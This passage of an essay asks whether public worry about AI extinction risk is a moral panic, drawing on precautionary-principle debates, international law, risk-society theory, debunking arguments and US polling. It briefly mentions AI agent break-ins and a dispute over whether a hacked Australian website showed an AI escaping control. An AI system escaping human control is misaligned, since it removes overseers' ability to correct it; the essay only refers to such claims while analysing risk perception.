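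If people avert a disaster they believed was fated, it was never fated. Dupuy liked to retell a story by the philosopher Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of being ignored, puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that he is grieving for the people who will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that the mourning will turn out to be false. Dupuy's answer to this paradox was to treat the disaster as our destiny but allow that an accident might still prevent it.

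The carpenter in the story comes because he thinks an ark will help. If he thought the deaths were certain, he would have no reason to build one. Fatalism about AI could do active harm, because an executive who is sure that somebody will build a dangerous system has an excuse to build it first. A conditional warning avoids this problem. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is about as gloomy as a forecaster can be, expects disaster only if somebody builds superintelligence, so his listeners still have something to prevent.

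### When every option carries a risk

The best-known criticism of precaution comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no directions at all", because a rule against creating any risk of harm, applied consistently, forbids both action and inaction. It forbids a new technology that might kill people, but it also forbids banning that technology, since people might die for lack of it. With AI, releasing a powerful system might lead to disaster, and holding it back might delay a drug. A licensing scheme might leave a few companies in charge, and enforcing a worldwide ban might start a war.

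Sunstein then asked why so many people find the rule helpful. He thought it was because they notice only some of the risks:

- They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain.
- They trust nature more than human inventions.
- They think of air crashes more readily than heat waves.
- They forget about probability when an outcome is frightening.
- They overlook the side effects of regulation.

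Some of this applies to AI. People can picture the jobs they already have more easily than jobs that do not exist yet, and films have made robot uprisings very easy to picture. But these habits of mind are not evidence that a danger is small, and they can even lead people to worry too little, because nobody can remember an AI catastrophe.

Opponents of AI regulation who cite Sunstein tend to leave out his later paper, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), in which he argued that precautions against the worst case make sense when a catastrophe is possible. People underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Nobody can work out the odds of some dangers.

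*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) adds that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option", which means giving something up now to be able to prevent the harm later. For example, a company could keep a powerful model on its own secure servers instead of publishing it for anyone to download. It would lose some users, but it could still withdraw the model if something went wrong.

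Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* discusses a rule for choosing when the odds are unknown. Under this rule, called maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two offers. The first ends in either $100 or being shot, and the second in either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would be wise to take the second. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million, the first might be better.

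Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, thought the maximin rule was reasonable when people have no reliable odds, when the worst outcome is unacceptable, and when they care little about what they give up by playing safe. He also required the threat to be realistic. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and experts' estimates of its likelihood differ so much that they may not count as reliable odds. The third condition is harder to meet, because people could give up a great deal if AI turns out to cure diseases. Gardiner also thought genetically modified crops were a good case for the rule, and that case looks much weaker after decades in which people have eaten them, which is a reason to be careful about applying the rule to AI.

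Sunstein returned to the subject in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which mentions AI as a possible case. He warns against eliminating the worst case if doing so would be very costly or risky, sacrifice large benefits or even "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. An article in Lawfare, by contrast, presents AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. The two positions are closer when applied to a particular measure. A cautious regulator could require a month of safety tests before release on fairly thin evidence of danger, because the delay would sacrifice very little even if AI is as beneficial as its makers hope. A permanent ban would need far stronger evidence, because it would sacrifice everything AI might achieve.

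### Precaution as a way of asking questions

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, describes precaution as a way of examining the choices when knowledge is incomplete, not as a rule for making decisions (*Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, 2016). He says regulators should apply the same scrutiny to every option, including doing nothing, so precaution doesn't lead to the paralysis Sunstein describes. They may choose a labelling rule, a licence, a monitoring scheme or a liability law instead of a ban. Stirling also argues that precaution steers innovation without stopping it, because holding back one technology usually helps another, as restraint on nuclear power helped renewable energy.

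He objects to conventional risk assessment because it treats every unknown as a probability. He distinguishes four states of knowledge, based on whether people can define the possible outcomes and whether they can work out the odds. There are examples of all four in AI.

| | **People can define the outcomes** | **People cannot agree on or foresee the outcomes** |
|---|---|---|
| **They know the odds** | *Risk*: how often a well-tested program misses a tumour on a scan | *Ambiguity*: whether a chatbot that lonely people enjoy is good for them |
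| **They do not know the odds** | *Uncertainty*: whether people will lose control of an advanced system | *Ignorance*: harms that nobody has thought of yet |

More testing can improve an estimate of the missed tumours, but it cannot settle what is good for lonely people, because they and their doctors may value different things. Stirling recommends responding to ignorance by searching for gaps in knowledge, consulting people outside the usual specialisms and comparing alternatives. He also wants regulators to question a product's supposed benefits as hard as its dangers. He cites DES, a drug for pregnant women that regulators licensed without looking closely enough at whether it worked. A regulator who followed this advice would ask for evidence that an AI system will find cures as well as evidence that it might kill people.

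This version of precaution is hard to object to, partly because it requires so little. Sunstein also wants regulators to look at the risks on every side. Neither approach settles what a government should do if the experts still disagree afterwards, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun probably would. Stirling is also too quick to blame hostility to precaution on powerful interests. The makers of asbestos and leaded petrol did exploit uncertainty, but that does not answer Sunstein's argument.

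Industry groups often set an "innovation principle" against the precautionary principle. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that rival interest groups promote the two in debates about AI, and asks whether they are incompatible. They conflict if precaution means refusing every system that nobody has proved safe and the innovation principle means approving every system that nobody has proved dangerous. But Stirling's kind of precautionary scrutiny is compatible with an innovation principle that only requires counting the benefits people miss when they never get to use an invention.

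### A legal duty to act

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether that risk exists.

They first argue that the precautionary principle now extends beyond environmental law. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology include it, and a European Union court has applied it to health and consumer safety. They therefore regard it as a general principle of international law, which would cover AI. They then argue that it requires states to act, rather than merely allowing them to. In 2011, for instance, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states' duty of care applies even where the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

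Human rights law provides the rest of the argument. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them, even when the threat comes from a private company or the victims live in another country. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that the duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. Druzin and his colleagues conclude that states must assess the danger from AI and set up a system of rules, which could include licensing and supervision.

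Some advocates of precaution about AI answer people who want to wait for better evidence by recalling the climate negotiations of 1991. Vanuatu's ambassador said then that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof, and added, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Several rulings count against Druzin and colleagues' argument, and they record many of these in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The European Court of Human Rights has in some cases required a "real and immediate" risk to life. Druzin and colleagues also rely on a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about rising seas, in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. But the committee's majority found that Australia had not violated the islanders' right to life,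 partly because there was still time to protect them, and a government could make the same argument about AI.

The three professors think AI developers should have to prove their products safe, and that no state should allow a product onto the market until people fully understand its possible harms. These are their most demanding proposals and the weakest part of their argument. They amount to the strong version of precaution, with all the problems that Sunstein found in it. The professors concede that this version lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way in a 2010 case about pulp mills. They also emphasize the general agreement that the risk of extinction is "non-zero". But even a tiny risk is non-zero, and a court looking for plausible indications would want to hear how extinction might happen.

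Enforcement would be difficult even if a court accepted everything else. Druzin and his colleagues favour human rights law because it has bodies that can hear complaints. But the United States has never let individuals take complaints against it to the Human Rights Committee, and China has not ratified the treaty the committee oversees. Most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

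The law may be more useful to a government that already wants to act. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges ruled in 2001 that a country setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view from "qualified and respected" sources. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio would surely qualify, so a country that restricted a foreign AI system to protect its people's health could cite them if another country complained.

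## Whether the risk society label answers the charge of panic

A country that cited Geoffrey Hinton to defend a ban on an AI system would be treating AI as a hazard like asbestos. People who worry about AI can make the same comparison to answer the charge of panic. They can say that critics who talk about moral panic have picked the wrong theory, because AI belongs with nuclear power and climate change rather than with rowdy teenagers like the Mods and Rockers.

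The sociologist Sheldon Ungar drew this distinction in a 2001 article, "Moral Panic versus the Risk Society". In a moral panic, powerful people point to a folk devil and experts support them. Risk society anxieties more often start among ordinary people and interest groups, who argue over scientific claims that nobody can settle. Blame passes from one institution to another, in what Ungar called "roulette dynamics", and tends to end with the routine practices of a faceless organisation. Officials are often the targets, as they were over nuclear power. Ungar also thought disproportion was not an issue in the same way, because the danger lies in the future and nobody can measure it yet.

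Cavanagh (2007), in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, tested this contrast on British press coverage of the internet, mainly between 1995 and 2000, and found both patterns in the same coverage. Worry about AI is also mixed, so it helps to split the charge of panic into its separate claims and ask whether the risk society label answers each one.

### Folk devils, volatility and orchestration

Blame for AI accidents does shift as Ungar describes. Commentators on the Hugging Face and Australian hacks variously blamed the system, its engineers and weak website security. Neither story has an obvious folk devil comparable to the Mods or Rockers.

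People can hate a folk devil and blame negligent institutions at the same time. In the newspapers Cavanagh studied, the folk devil was the paedophile lurking in a chatroom. But in August 1996 the *Observer* also singled out two people in the internet business, one of them a director of a company that provided access to illegal photographs. Four days later the *Telegraph* blamed the governments of Holland and Sweden. Cavanagh thinks these stories reinforced each other. Because the press described the paedophile as ill rather than evil, like a force of nature, the people who had failed to stop him looked more culpable.

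A risk society can also create its own outsiders. *On Folk Devils, Moral Panics and New Wave Public Health* (2023) draws on Ulrich Beck to argue that people who do nothing to reduce a risk come to look dangerous to everyone else. An AI executive who refuses to slow down could easily be seen this way. Some hostility to AI is already physical. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, has spent years warning about AI, so the vandals apparently did not single out people who ignore the risk.

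The risk society label is most useful for answering the charge that the fear is volatile. Bregman defends warnings that go back ten years, and a fear that has lasted that long has not flared up and died down. Sharp could therefore call ten days of public conversation absurd without giving up the worry.

Still, a baseless fear can last a long time. Garland counts the European witch-craze of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries as a moral panic. Rohloff and Wright (2010), in *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, complain that researchers usually study panics as short episodes and neglect the longer processes that feed them. They cite Goode and Ben-Yehuda's view that even a panic that seems to end without effect can prepare people for the next one.

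Cavanagh thinks fears about technology last especially long because the remedies renew them. Parents install software to block pornography, see how much of it there really is, and worry more. AI safety testing could have the same effect, since testers who look harder for bad behaviour will find more of it.

The risk society label fits AI least well on the question of who orchestrates the alarm. Ungar expected risk society fears to come from the grassroots, but researchers and the heads of AI companies were warning of extinction well before crowds were protesting. As Rohloff and Wright explain, Goode and Ben-Yehuda distinguished panics that begin with widespread public feeling, panics that interest groups promote, and panics that an elite engineers to avoid solving a problem whose solution would hurt it. Ball's claim in the *Prospect* essay that the industry has imposed the extinction story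 comes close to describing an engineered panic. Strom (2026) describes one outright in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, calling the current alarm an attempt to form a cartel that would make the leading AI companies too big to fail.

People sometimes engineer panics. Garland cites research showing that Acid House record producers did all they could to provoke one about Ecstasy at raves, for the free publicity. With AI, the evidence points more towards an interest group of campaigners and researchers trying to draw attention to a danger they believe in. Jacob Coxon's resignation, for example, makes little sense as part of a marketing plan.

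The source of a fear can also change. In Cavanagh's study, journalists raised the first alarm about the internet, police and ministers dominated the coverage until early 1997, and pressure groups became more prominent later. Worry about AI has similarly spread from specialists to the public. Luccioni and LaCroix mention students who have booed references to AI at graduation ceremonies. Those students may have been more worried about jobs than extinction, so their anger is weak evidence of a grassroots fear of extinction.

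### Disproportion

Ungar's reason for setting disproportion aside would be a bad defence for anyone who worries about AI. If nobody can judge whether a fear about the future is excessive, people who worry about AI cannot claim that their fear is reasonable. The same argument could also be used to defend the fear that a particle collider experiment might destroy the planet.

It is also untrue of many manufactured risks. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism was the kind Beck described, because it concerned a product of medical science and an effect that parents could not check for themselves. The Finnish study could still show that the fear was mistaken. Researchers can test some AI worries in the same way. Luccioni and LaCroix cite evidence that early fears about AI companions isolating people were often exaggerated. They also point out that "AI" has no single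 clear meaning, so a critic who calls the alarm disproportionate has to specify which alarm and which systems.

The idea that proportion does not apply comes from Beck, who was inconsistent about it. In *Den anden modernitet*, a critical study of the theory, Rasborg notes that Beck equated a risk with the public's definition of it. But Beck also held that dangers grow faster the less people acknowledge them, which is possible only if the dangers exist before anyone defines them. Beck called his position "reflexive realism" and was content to use whichever view suited the question.

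People who worry about AI can't be relaxed about whether the danger exists apart from what people say about it. If it didn't, governments could remove it by getting people to talk about something else. A real danger has some actual size, however hard that is to discover, so people can be too alarmed about it or not alarmed enough.

Critics also have trouble showing that a fear is out of proportion. The criminologist Richard Sparks, whom Cavanagh quotes, observed that calling a fear excessive assumes a "hypothetically appropriate level of fear" to compare it with. Sceptics such as Simon Watney argue that sociologists who find a reaction disproportionate are comparing it only with their own picture of the world. Garland thinks this goes too far. He argues that researchers can find out with some objectivity how common or damaging something is, though people will still disagree about how wrong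 it is.

Garland's answer is useful for AI. How likely people are to lose control of an advanced system is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it well, but how much they should give up to make that less likely is partly a moral question. Two people who both put the chance at 5 per cent may disagree about how much to give up. Some critics who call AI worry disproportionate may accept the 5 per cent estimate but think it wrong to hold back a useful technology because of it.

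An expert on panics can easily get the facts wrong. Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown when he set out to write a book debunking the claim that child pornography on the internet was a major problem. Garland reports that the investigation convinced Jenkins that it was. The newspapers Cavanagh discusses covered this fear with lurid headlines and a folk devil, and Jenkins would have been wrong if he had judged the problem by that coverage.

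Sometimes nobody has a good estimate of a danger for years. Garland thinks the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 met all the usual criteria for a moral panic, but the sociologists a journalist interviewed six months later refused to call it one. They did not know how likely another attack was, and Garland suspects they also thought it indecent to debunk people's grief. Books and articles describing the reaction as a moral panic appeared some years later.

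Garland contrasts panic with its opposite, denial, which Stanley Cohen also studied. People in denial may insist that nothing happened, that what happened was not what it seemed, or that it was not really bad. Lewis's account of the Australian hack resembles the second claim, since he accepted that the breach was serious but denied that it showed AI escaping control. Labelling his account denial, or Hinton's warning a panic, does not prove either of them wrong.

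### From an episode to a culture

The risk society label would not much trouble Frank Furedi, who blames the culture rather than a passing scare. In the spiked essay he quotes Beck's remark that the spirit of the risk society "is expressed in the statement *I am afraid!*" Beck meant this as a description of how people respond to new dangers, but Furedi uses it to show that fear has become part of how people see themselves. Someone who told him that AI worry is a risk society concern, and therefore not a panic, would only be giving a better description of the culture he already criticizes.

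On this view, a lasting fear led by experts is worse than a panic, because a panic fades, while a fear with its own institutes and advisory panels can continue after the evidence has gone against it. Furedi's example is a British expert group on mobile phones, which found no known threat to health but still wanted officials to take anxiety about phone masts seriously, because the anxiety might make people ill.

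Furedi also calls modern fear "free-floating", meaning that it passes from one object to another without a logical connection. Lind compares AI extinction with the Covid panic, and Strom has described AI doom as the millennium bug, climate change and Covid rolled into one. Both comparisons suggest that an old fear has moved to a new object. Covid is an odd choice of comparison, since it killed millions of people.

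The sociologist Alan Scott posed the choice between these views in the title of his 2000 essay "Risk Society or Angst Society?", which compares Beck with Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky. People in a risk society are anxious because the dangers have grown, while people in an angst society are anxious for other reasons and would find something to fear anyway.

Beck favoured the first answer. He supposed that dangers grow unnoticed until they are so extensive that people cannot help seeing them. Rasborg agrees with critics who say that this treats public alarm as a simple reflex and leaves out culture, everyday habits and the media. The critics can also point to longer lives. In Denmark, life expectancy rose from 45.6 years in 1880 to 73.7 in the late 1990s for men, and from 47.4 to 78.6 for women. Even Anthony Giddens accepted that life had not necessarily become riskier overall, though he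 thought that the kinds of risk had changed. The life expectancy figures are good evidence that people in rich countries worry too much about everyday life, but we can infer little from them about a catastrophe that has never happened.

Cavanagh's answer is less hostile to the worriers, but it makes the label an even weaker defence against the charge of panic. She argues that risks and moral panics are "selective framings" of social anxieties, so journalists can present the same worry in moral or technical terms. British papers did both at once. They reported that one in five children aged nine to 16 had used a chatroom and that one in ten had met somebody in person after an online encounter. Cavanagh thinks these figures, which looked like a risk assessment, were there to persuade. A critic could say the same about percentage estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI.

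If Cavanagh is right, calling AI worry a risk society concern instead of a panic only changes the frame, and nobody can learn from either label whether the danger is real. Her evidence doesn't fully support her conclusion, though. She shows that newspapers mixed two ways of talking, but they might have been reporting two separate worries, one about children meeting criminals and another about what a new technology would do to everyone.

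### What the label does rescue

The risk society label still helps defend worry about AI, because it changes what a critic has to prove. *Botched Ebola Vaccine Trials in Ghana* (2021) draws the usual distinction between moral panic, which concerns threatened values, and risk society, which concerns possible irreversible catastrophes from technology or industry. Fear of extinction plainly belongs with the second, so the most important evidence is what AI systems can do and how they behave in tests. Cohen explained the reaction to the Mods and Rockers by pointing to a social group that felt its way of life slipping away, but that kind of theory does little to explain why computer scientists are frightened of their own work.

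The distinction is less clear for other AI worries. Garland warns against drawing it too sharply, because a reaction that begins with dangers to health often ends with judgments about how others live. Reactions to people who fall in love with chatbots could easily change in the same way.

The label also helps critics avoid concluding from a fortnight of silly newspaper coverage that there was nothing to worry about. A critic who accepts this can still make Furedi's accusation against the whole culture, but would need much more evidence. Furedi himself conceded that nobody had shown that people were more afraid than in the past. Cultures are also seldom uniform. *Pervasive Uncertainty in Second Modernity* cites interviews in which John Tulloch and Deborah Lupton found that people's responses to risk varied with gender, age, occupation and nationality. This finding is awkward for Beck, whose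 theory suggested more uniformity, and equally for anyone who diagnoses a single culture of fear.

### Whether a fear's cause shows that it is false

Even if Furedi is right about the culture, AI could still pose a serious danger. His theory would be a debunking explanation, which accounts for why people hold a belief equally well whether or not the belief is true. If people would have been afraid anyway, their fear is almost no evidence about the danger.

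A calculation with invented numbers shows the extent of this. Suppose people suspect 1,000 new technologies of being dangerous, and 200 of them are. In a discerning society, people raise the alarm about 90 per cent of the dangerous technologies and only 20 per cent of the others, which makes 180 true alarms and 160 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 53 per cent.

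If the society is so anxious that it also raises the alarm about 80 per cent of the harmless technologies, there are still 180 true alarms but 640 false ones. An alarm then raises the chance that a technology is harmful only to about 22 per cent. The table adds a third society, which tends to fear the wrong things.

| | Alarm if the danger is serious | Alarm if it is not | Chance of serious danger after an alarm | Chance of serious danger after no alarm |
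|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discerning society** | 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| **Anxious society** | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| **Society that fears the wrong things** | 40% | 80% | 11% | 43% |

Scott's question is partly about which row describes our society. In Beck's risk society, alarm follows danger fairly closely, so it is good evidence of danger. In Furedi's anxious society, alarm is almost worthless as evidence. But even there, an alarm does not push the estimate below the initial 20 per cent, because debunking it removes a reason to believe in the danger without giving any reason to believe in safety. So if 20 per cent was enough to justify safety tests before the alarm was debunked, it still is.

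The numbers support Furedi in another way. People in the anxious society learn little from an alarm, and the absence of one reassures them less than it reassures people in the discerning society. If Western societies do sound the alarm about nearly everything, they have damaged a useful warning system, which would be a serious loss even if AI is as dangerous as Hinton fears.

An alarm counts as evidence of safety only in the last row, where people raise the alarm more often when the danger is not serious than when it is. Barry Glassner comes closest to claiming this when he says Americans are afraid of the wrong things. He would have to show that it holds as a general rule, but in his own example of drunk driving, people became alarmed about a large danger and reduced it.

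The 20 per cent has to be based on something else, such as tests of AI systems, accidents, and arguments about how a disaster could happen. A theory about culture does not affect any of these. Specialists' alarm also needs to be treated separately from the public's, because a general mood of anxiety better explains why newspaper readers are frightened than why Hinton left Google.

Ball gives a different reason for ignoring the specialists, arguing in the September article that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Bregman defends their record, saying that events are now five months ahead of their scariest predictions. Bregman has the stronger case on the pace of AI progress. But if Ball were right, the proper response would be to ignore the specialists and return to the other evidence, not to assume the opposite of what they say.

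Debunking can become a habit. Rohloff and Wright argue that researchers who study moral panics assume the reaction is misguided because they aim to expose it. Garland describes the effect on criminology in the 1970s, when many scholars used the idea of moral panic to dismiss claims that crime was rising. Recorded crime kept rising, and by the end of the decade Jock Young, who may have been the first of these scholars to use the phrase "moral panic" in print, was leading a group that urged colleagues to take crime seriously.

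### What could refute the diagnosis

To its credit, some of Furedi's evidence could have proved him wrong about the change in language. Searches found that the *New York Times* did not mention "vulnerable groups" at all between 1973 and 1979, and that academic papers linking children with vulnerability rose from fewer than ten a year in the late 1980s to well over 150 a year in the 1990s.

The inference from language to fear is weaker. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, reports Ungar's complaint that researchers who lack direct evidence of public concern, such as boycotts or protests, use press coverage and new laws instead. Journalists and legislators produce these, and they may be more or less worried than the public. The complaint applies equally to counting words in newspapers and academic journals.

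Enthusiasm for new technology is evidence against Furedi's diagnosis of a culture that habitually meets change with fear. Cavanagh found that British newspapers also presented the internet as a source of community and political renewal, and Luccioni and LaCroix list promises that AI will bring an "age of abundance" and cure all diseases. Furedi could reply that companies make these promises and the public does not believe them, which surveys could check. A fairer test would be to rank countries by how much their officials and media talk about vulnerability, and to predict beforehand that people in the highest-ranking ones will fear AI most. If they did not, that would count against the diagnosis. Furedi makes no such prediction in the 2007 essay, so he can count frightened responses as symptoms and calm ones as exceptions.

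The diagnosis also has to cover people who fear regulation. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asks whether warnings about AI are an excuse for global control. Strom dismisses the fear of killer machines as a "PsyOp" that bypasses people's judgment, but warns of totalitarian information control, in which AI erases history and politicians decide what counts as reality. This danger would be technological, hard for ordinary people to detect and perhaps impossible to reverse, and Strom doesn't estimate how likely it is. By Furedi's standards this is worst-case thinking, whether or not the danger is real.

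Steven Pinker makes a milder version of the argument. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes him as writing that sowing fear about hypothetical disasters can itself endanger humanity. The survey replies that such concerns have sometimes helped prevent disasters, and that how people give the warning matters more. Pinker may be right that fear does harm, but he too is asking people to change their behaviour because of a future harm.

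If a culture of fear explains both the worry about AI and the worry about regulating it, it cannot be a reason to prefer one over the other. A critic who applies the diagnosis only to the other side needs independent evidence that the other side is mistaken, and that evidence would be enough to support the critic's case without the diagnosis.

Furedi faces the same difficulty. He writes that a mark of the present culture is that people treat fear as a threat in its own right, apart from whatever they are afraid of, but he says this in an essay titled "The only thing we have to fear is the 'culture of fear' itself". He could fairly answer that he has named particular harms, such as parents refusing a safe vaccine, and that anybody can check whether they are real. People who worry about AI can give the same answer when they point to the hacked Australian website.

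## Whether public anxiety has outgrown danger

Furedi's theory implies that people in rich countries have become more fearful while their lives have become safer. This is hard to test directly, because there are no opinion polls from 1850 to compare with today's, and how afraid people say they are depends partly on how fashionable fear is. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence in old books and in laboratory experiments where they make a threat rarer and watch how people respond.

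### Two centuries of the word "risk"

In *A brief history of risk*, Li, Hills and Hertwig (2020) measured how often the word "risk" appears in Google's collection of more than eight million scanned books. After allowing for the growth of publishing, they found that its use has risen about fourfold since the 1950s, mostly after 1970, with rises in French, German, Italian and Spanish too. The increasing amount of academic work in the collection might have caused the rise, but they found a similar one in a separate collection of American texts that keeps the balance between fiction and other genres steady.

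They also measured the tone of "risk" by averaging how pleasant present-day readers found the words that appeared near it. In the early 1800s, those words were more pleasant than the words near "danger", "fear", "hazard" or "death". By the end of the twentieth century, they were less pleasant than the words near "danger", "hazard" or "death".

So far this supports Furedi and Ulrich Beck. But the use of "danger" and "fear" fell steadily over the same two centuries, and Li and colleagues found no sign that public discussion had become more negative in general. Part of the explanation may be that "risk" became a technical word. In the American texts, the words closest to it in meaning in 1820 included "loss", "expense" and "trouble". By 2000 they included "disease", "diabetes" and "cancer". When doctors use "risk" in writing about cancer, it appears near negative words even if the doctors are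 calm. Furedi's count of "at risk" in British newspapers may partly reflect this change in vocabulary.

The subjects that writers linked with risk followed real dangers fairly well. War came first, attention to nuclear hazards peaked around 1985, and heart disease and cancer have been prominent since the 1970s. Writers began linking AIDS with risk within two years of the first American diagnosis in 1981. They did so most around 1995, when American deaths from AIDS also peaked, and less after 2000. This is a problem for Barry Glassner, who thinks people are afraid of the wrong things. It is less of a problem for Furedi, because writers can choose the right subjects and still worry about them too much.

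Books, like newspapers, may not reflect what their readers felt, and people could have replaced the word "fear" with "anxiety" or "stress" without becoming calmer. The study therefore weakens one kind of evidence for a culture of fear, but it cannot show that people are no more afraid than their ancestors were.

### When threats become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested one way fear might outlast danger. They showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each person was a threat. Other people had already rated the faces on a scale from harmless to menacing. For some students, half the faces came from the menacing end throughout. For the rest, that share fell in stages after the first 200 faces, from 50 per cent to 6 per cent. These students began to see threats in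 faces they had earlier judged harmless, while the first group kept to the same standard.

The effect also appeared when students judged whether dots were blue, and it persisted when the experimenters warned them that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent. In another version, 84 students acted as an ethics committee. As plainly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more borderline ones, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant and tell them it was a remedy for itching. Levari and colleagues suggest that this habit may help explain why most people think the world is getting worse despite falling poverty and violence.

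The students in the original dot experiment never found out whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the experiment with and without feedback after each answer, and analysed results from 51 people. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rare. With feedback, they called fewer of them blue, probably because they noticed their false alarms. The result with feedback matches older research on baggage screening, in which people miss more guns and knives when few bags contain any.

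If societies behave like these volunteers, which is a big assumption, people should become complacent about rare dangers when events quickly correct their mistakes, and oversensitive when nothing does. Furedi's "theoretical risks" and human extinction both belong to the second kind. But the effect may not be universal even in individuals. Albrecht and Spektor point out in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that other researchers found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's, and that nobody knows whether it lasts.

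The effect also applies poorly to AI. The students widened their idea of a threat because threats were disappearing, whereas break-ins by AI agents were a new problem in 2026. The faces they misjudged were borderline cases, but people who disagree about extinction disagree about whether it will happen, not whether it would be a harm. The effect might matter more for everyday complaints, if people came to count increasingly trivial chatbot mistakes as harm.

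### How much outlooks explain

Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky theorized that people fear whatever threatens their way of life. To test this, Wildavsky's collaborator Karl Dake wrote survey questions to measure whether someone was a hierarchist, an individualist or an egalitarian. Researchers could then check whether the answers predicted which dangers that person feared.

In surveys by the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, people's outlooks explained only about 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in how they rated risks. A French team that put Dake's questions to a large national sample in the 1990s got at most 6 per cent. Sjöberg thought he could explain 30 to 40 per cent by asking about people's attitude to a technology, their general sensitivity to risk and their specific fears. These factors predict the ratings better but don't do much to explain them, since people who fear radiation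 would be expected to rate nuclear power as risky.

Six per cent is also more than it sounds. Suppose half the public is egalitarian and half is individualist, and half the public is worried about some technology. If outlook explains 6 per cent of the variation in worry, about 62 per cent of egalitarians and 38 per cent of individualists will be worried. That is a large gap in political terms, but more than a third of each group disagrees with its own side, so one person's outlook doesn't reliably predict their fears.

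Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale and the theory's best-known defender, tested it with experiments as well as surveys. In 2009 he and his colleagues published a study of more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology. People who received no further information judged it in much the same way whatever their outlook. Those who read a balanced account of its benefits and risks divided, with individualists seeing more benefit and egalitarians more danger. Sjöberg's figures show that outlooks predict fear only weakly in general, but Kahan's experiment suggests that they can predict it much better when people start learning about a new technology.

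This may have happened with AI, though not in the way a fixed outlook would predict. Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats when the Pew Research Center began asking in 2021. By June 2025 the parties were level, and a year later 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Few people change their whole way of life in five years, so a change in outlook is unlikely to explain the shift. Kahan could reply that AI came to stand for something different, perhaps because people began to associate AI companies with a Republican White House. That is plausible, but anyone could have given a similar explanation if the parties had moved the other way.

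### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data. He used only surveys of randomly recruited people, because polls open to anyone sometimes produce absurd results. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, although the size of the gap depended on the question. A Quinnipiac University poll, for example, found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 per cent expected the opposite. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose.

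Pew Research Center has asked about AI in daily life every year since 2021, with slightly different wording in the first year. The table gives the results from its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| **2022** | 38% | 46% | 15% |
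| **2023** | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| **2024** | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| **2025** | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| **2026** | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped after ChatGPT appeared and has hardly changed since. A moral panic should have died down by now. But AI has become much more capable since 2023, so if concern closely followed the danger, it might have kept rising. The question asks people to weigh the dangers against the benefits, so perhaps concern has held steady because the benefits have grown too. Answers to other questions have changed more. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share who told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year.

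In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair if "risk" means any chance at all. But this is the kind of question Furedi complains about. Quinnipiac asked about what could potentially happen without asking how likely people thought it was or what they would give up to prevent it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 90 per cent could both sensibly answer "very concerned", so we cannot tell from the combined 73 per cent whether the public's fear is out of proportion.

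*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which found in October that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. This is closer to a question about policy, but people could give that answer because they worry about extinction, electricity bills or their children's homework.

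### Why Europe and North America worry more

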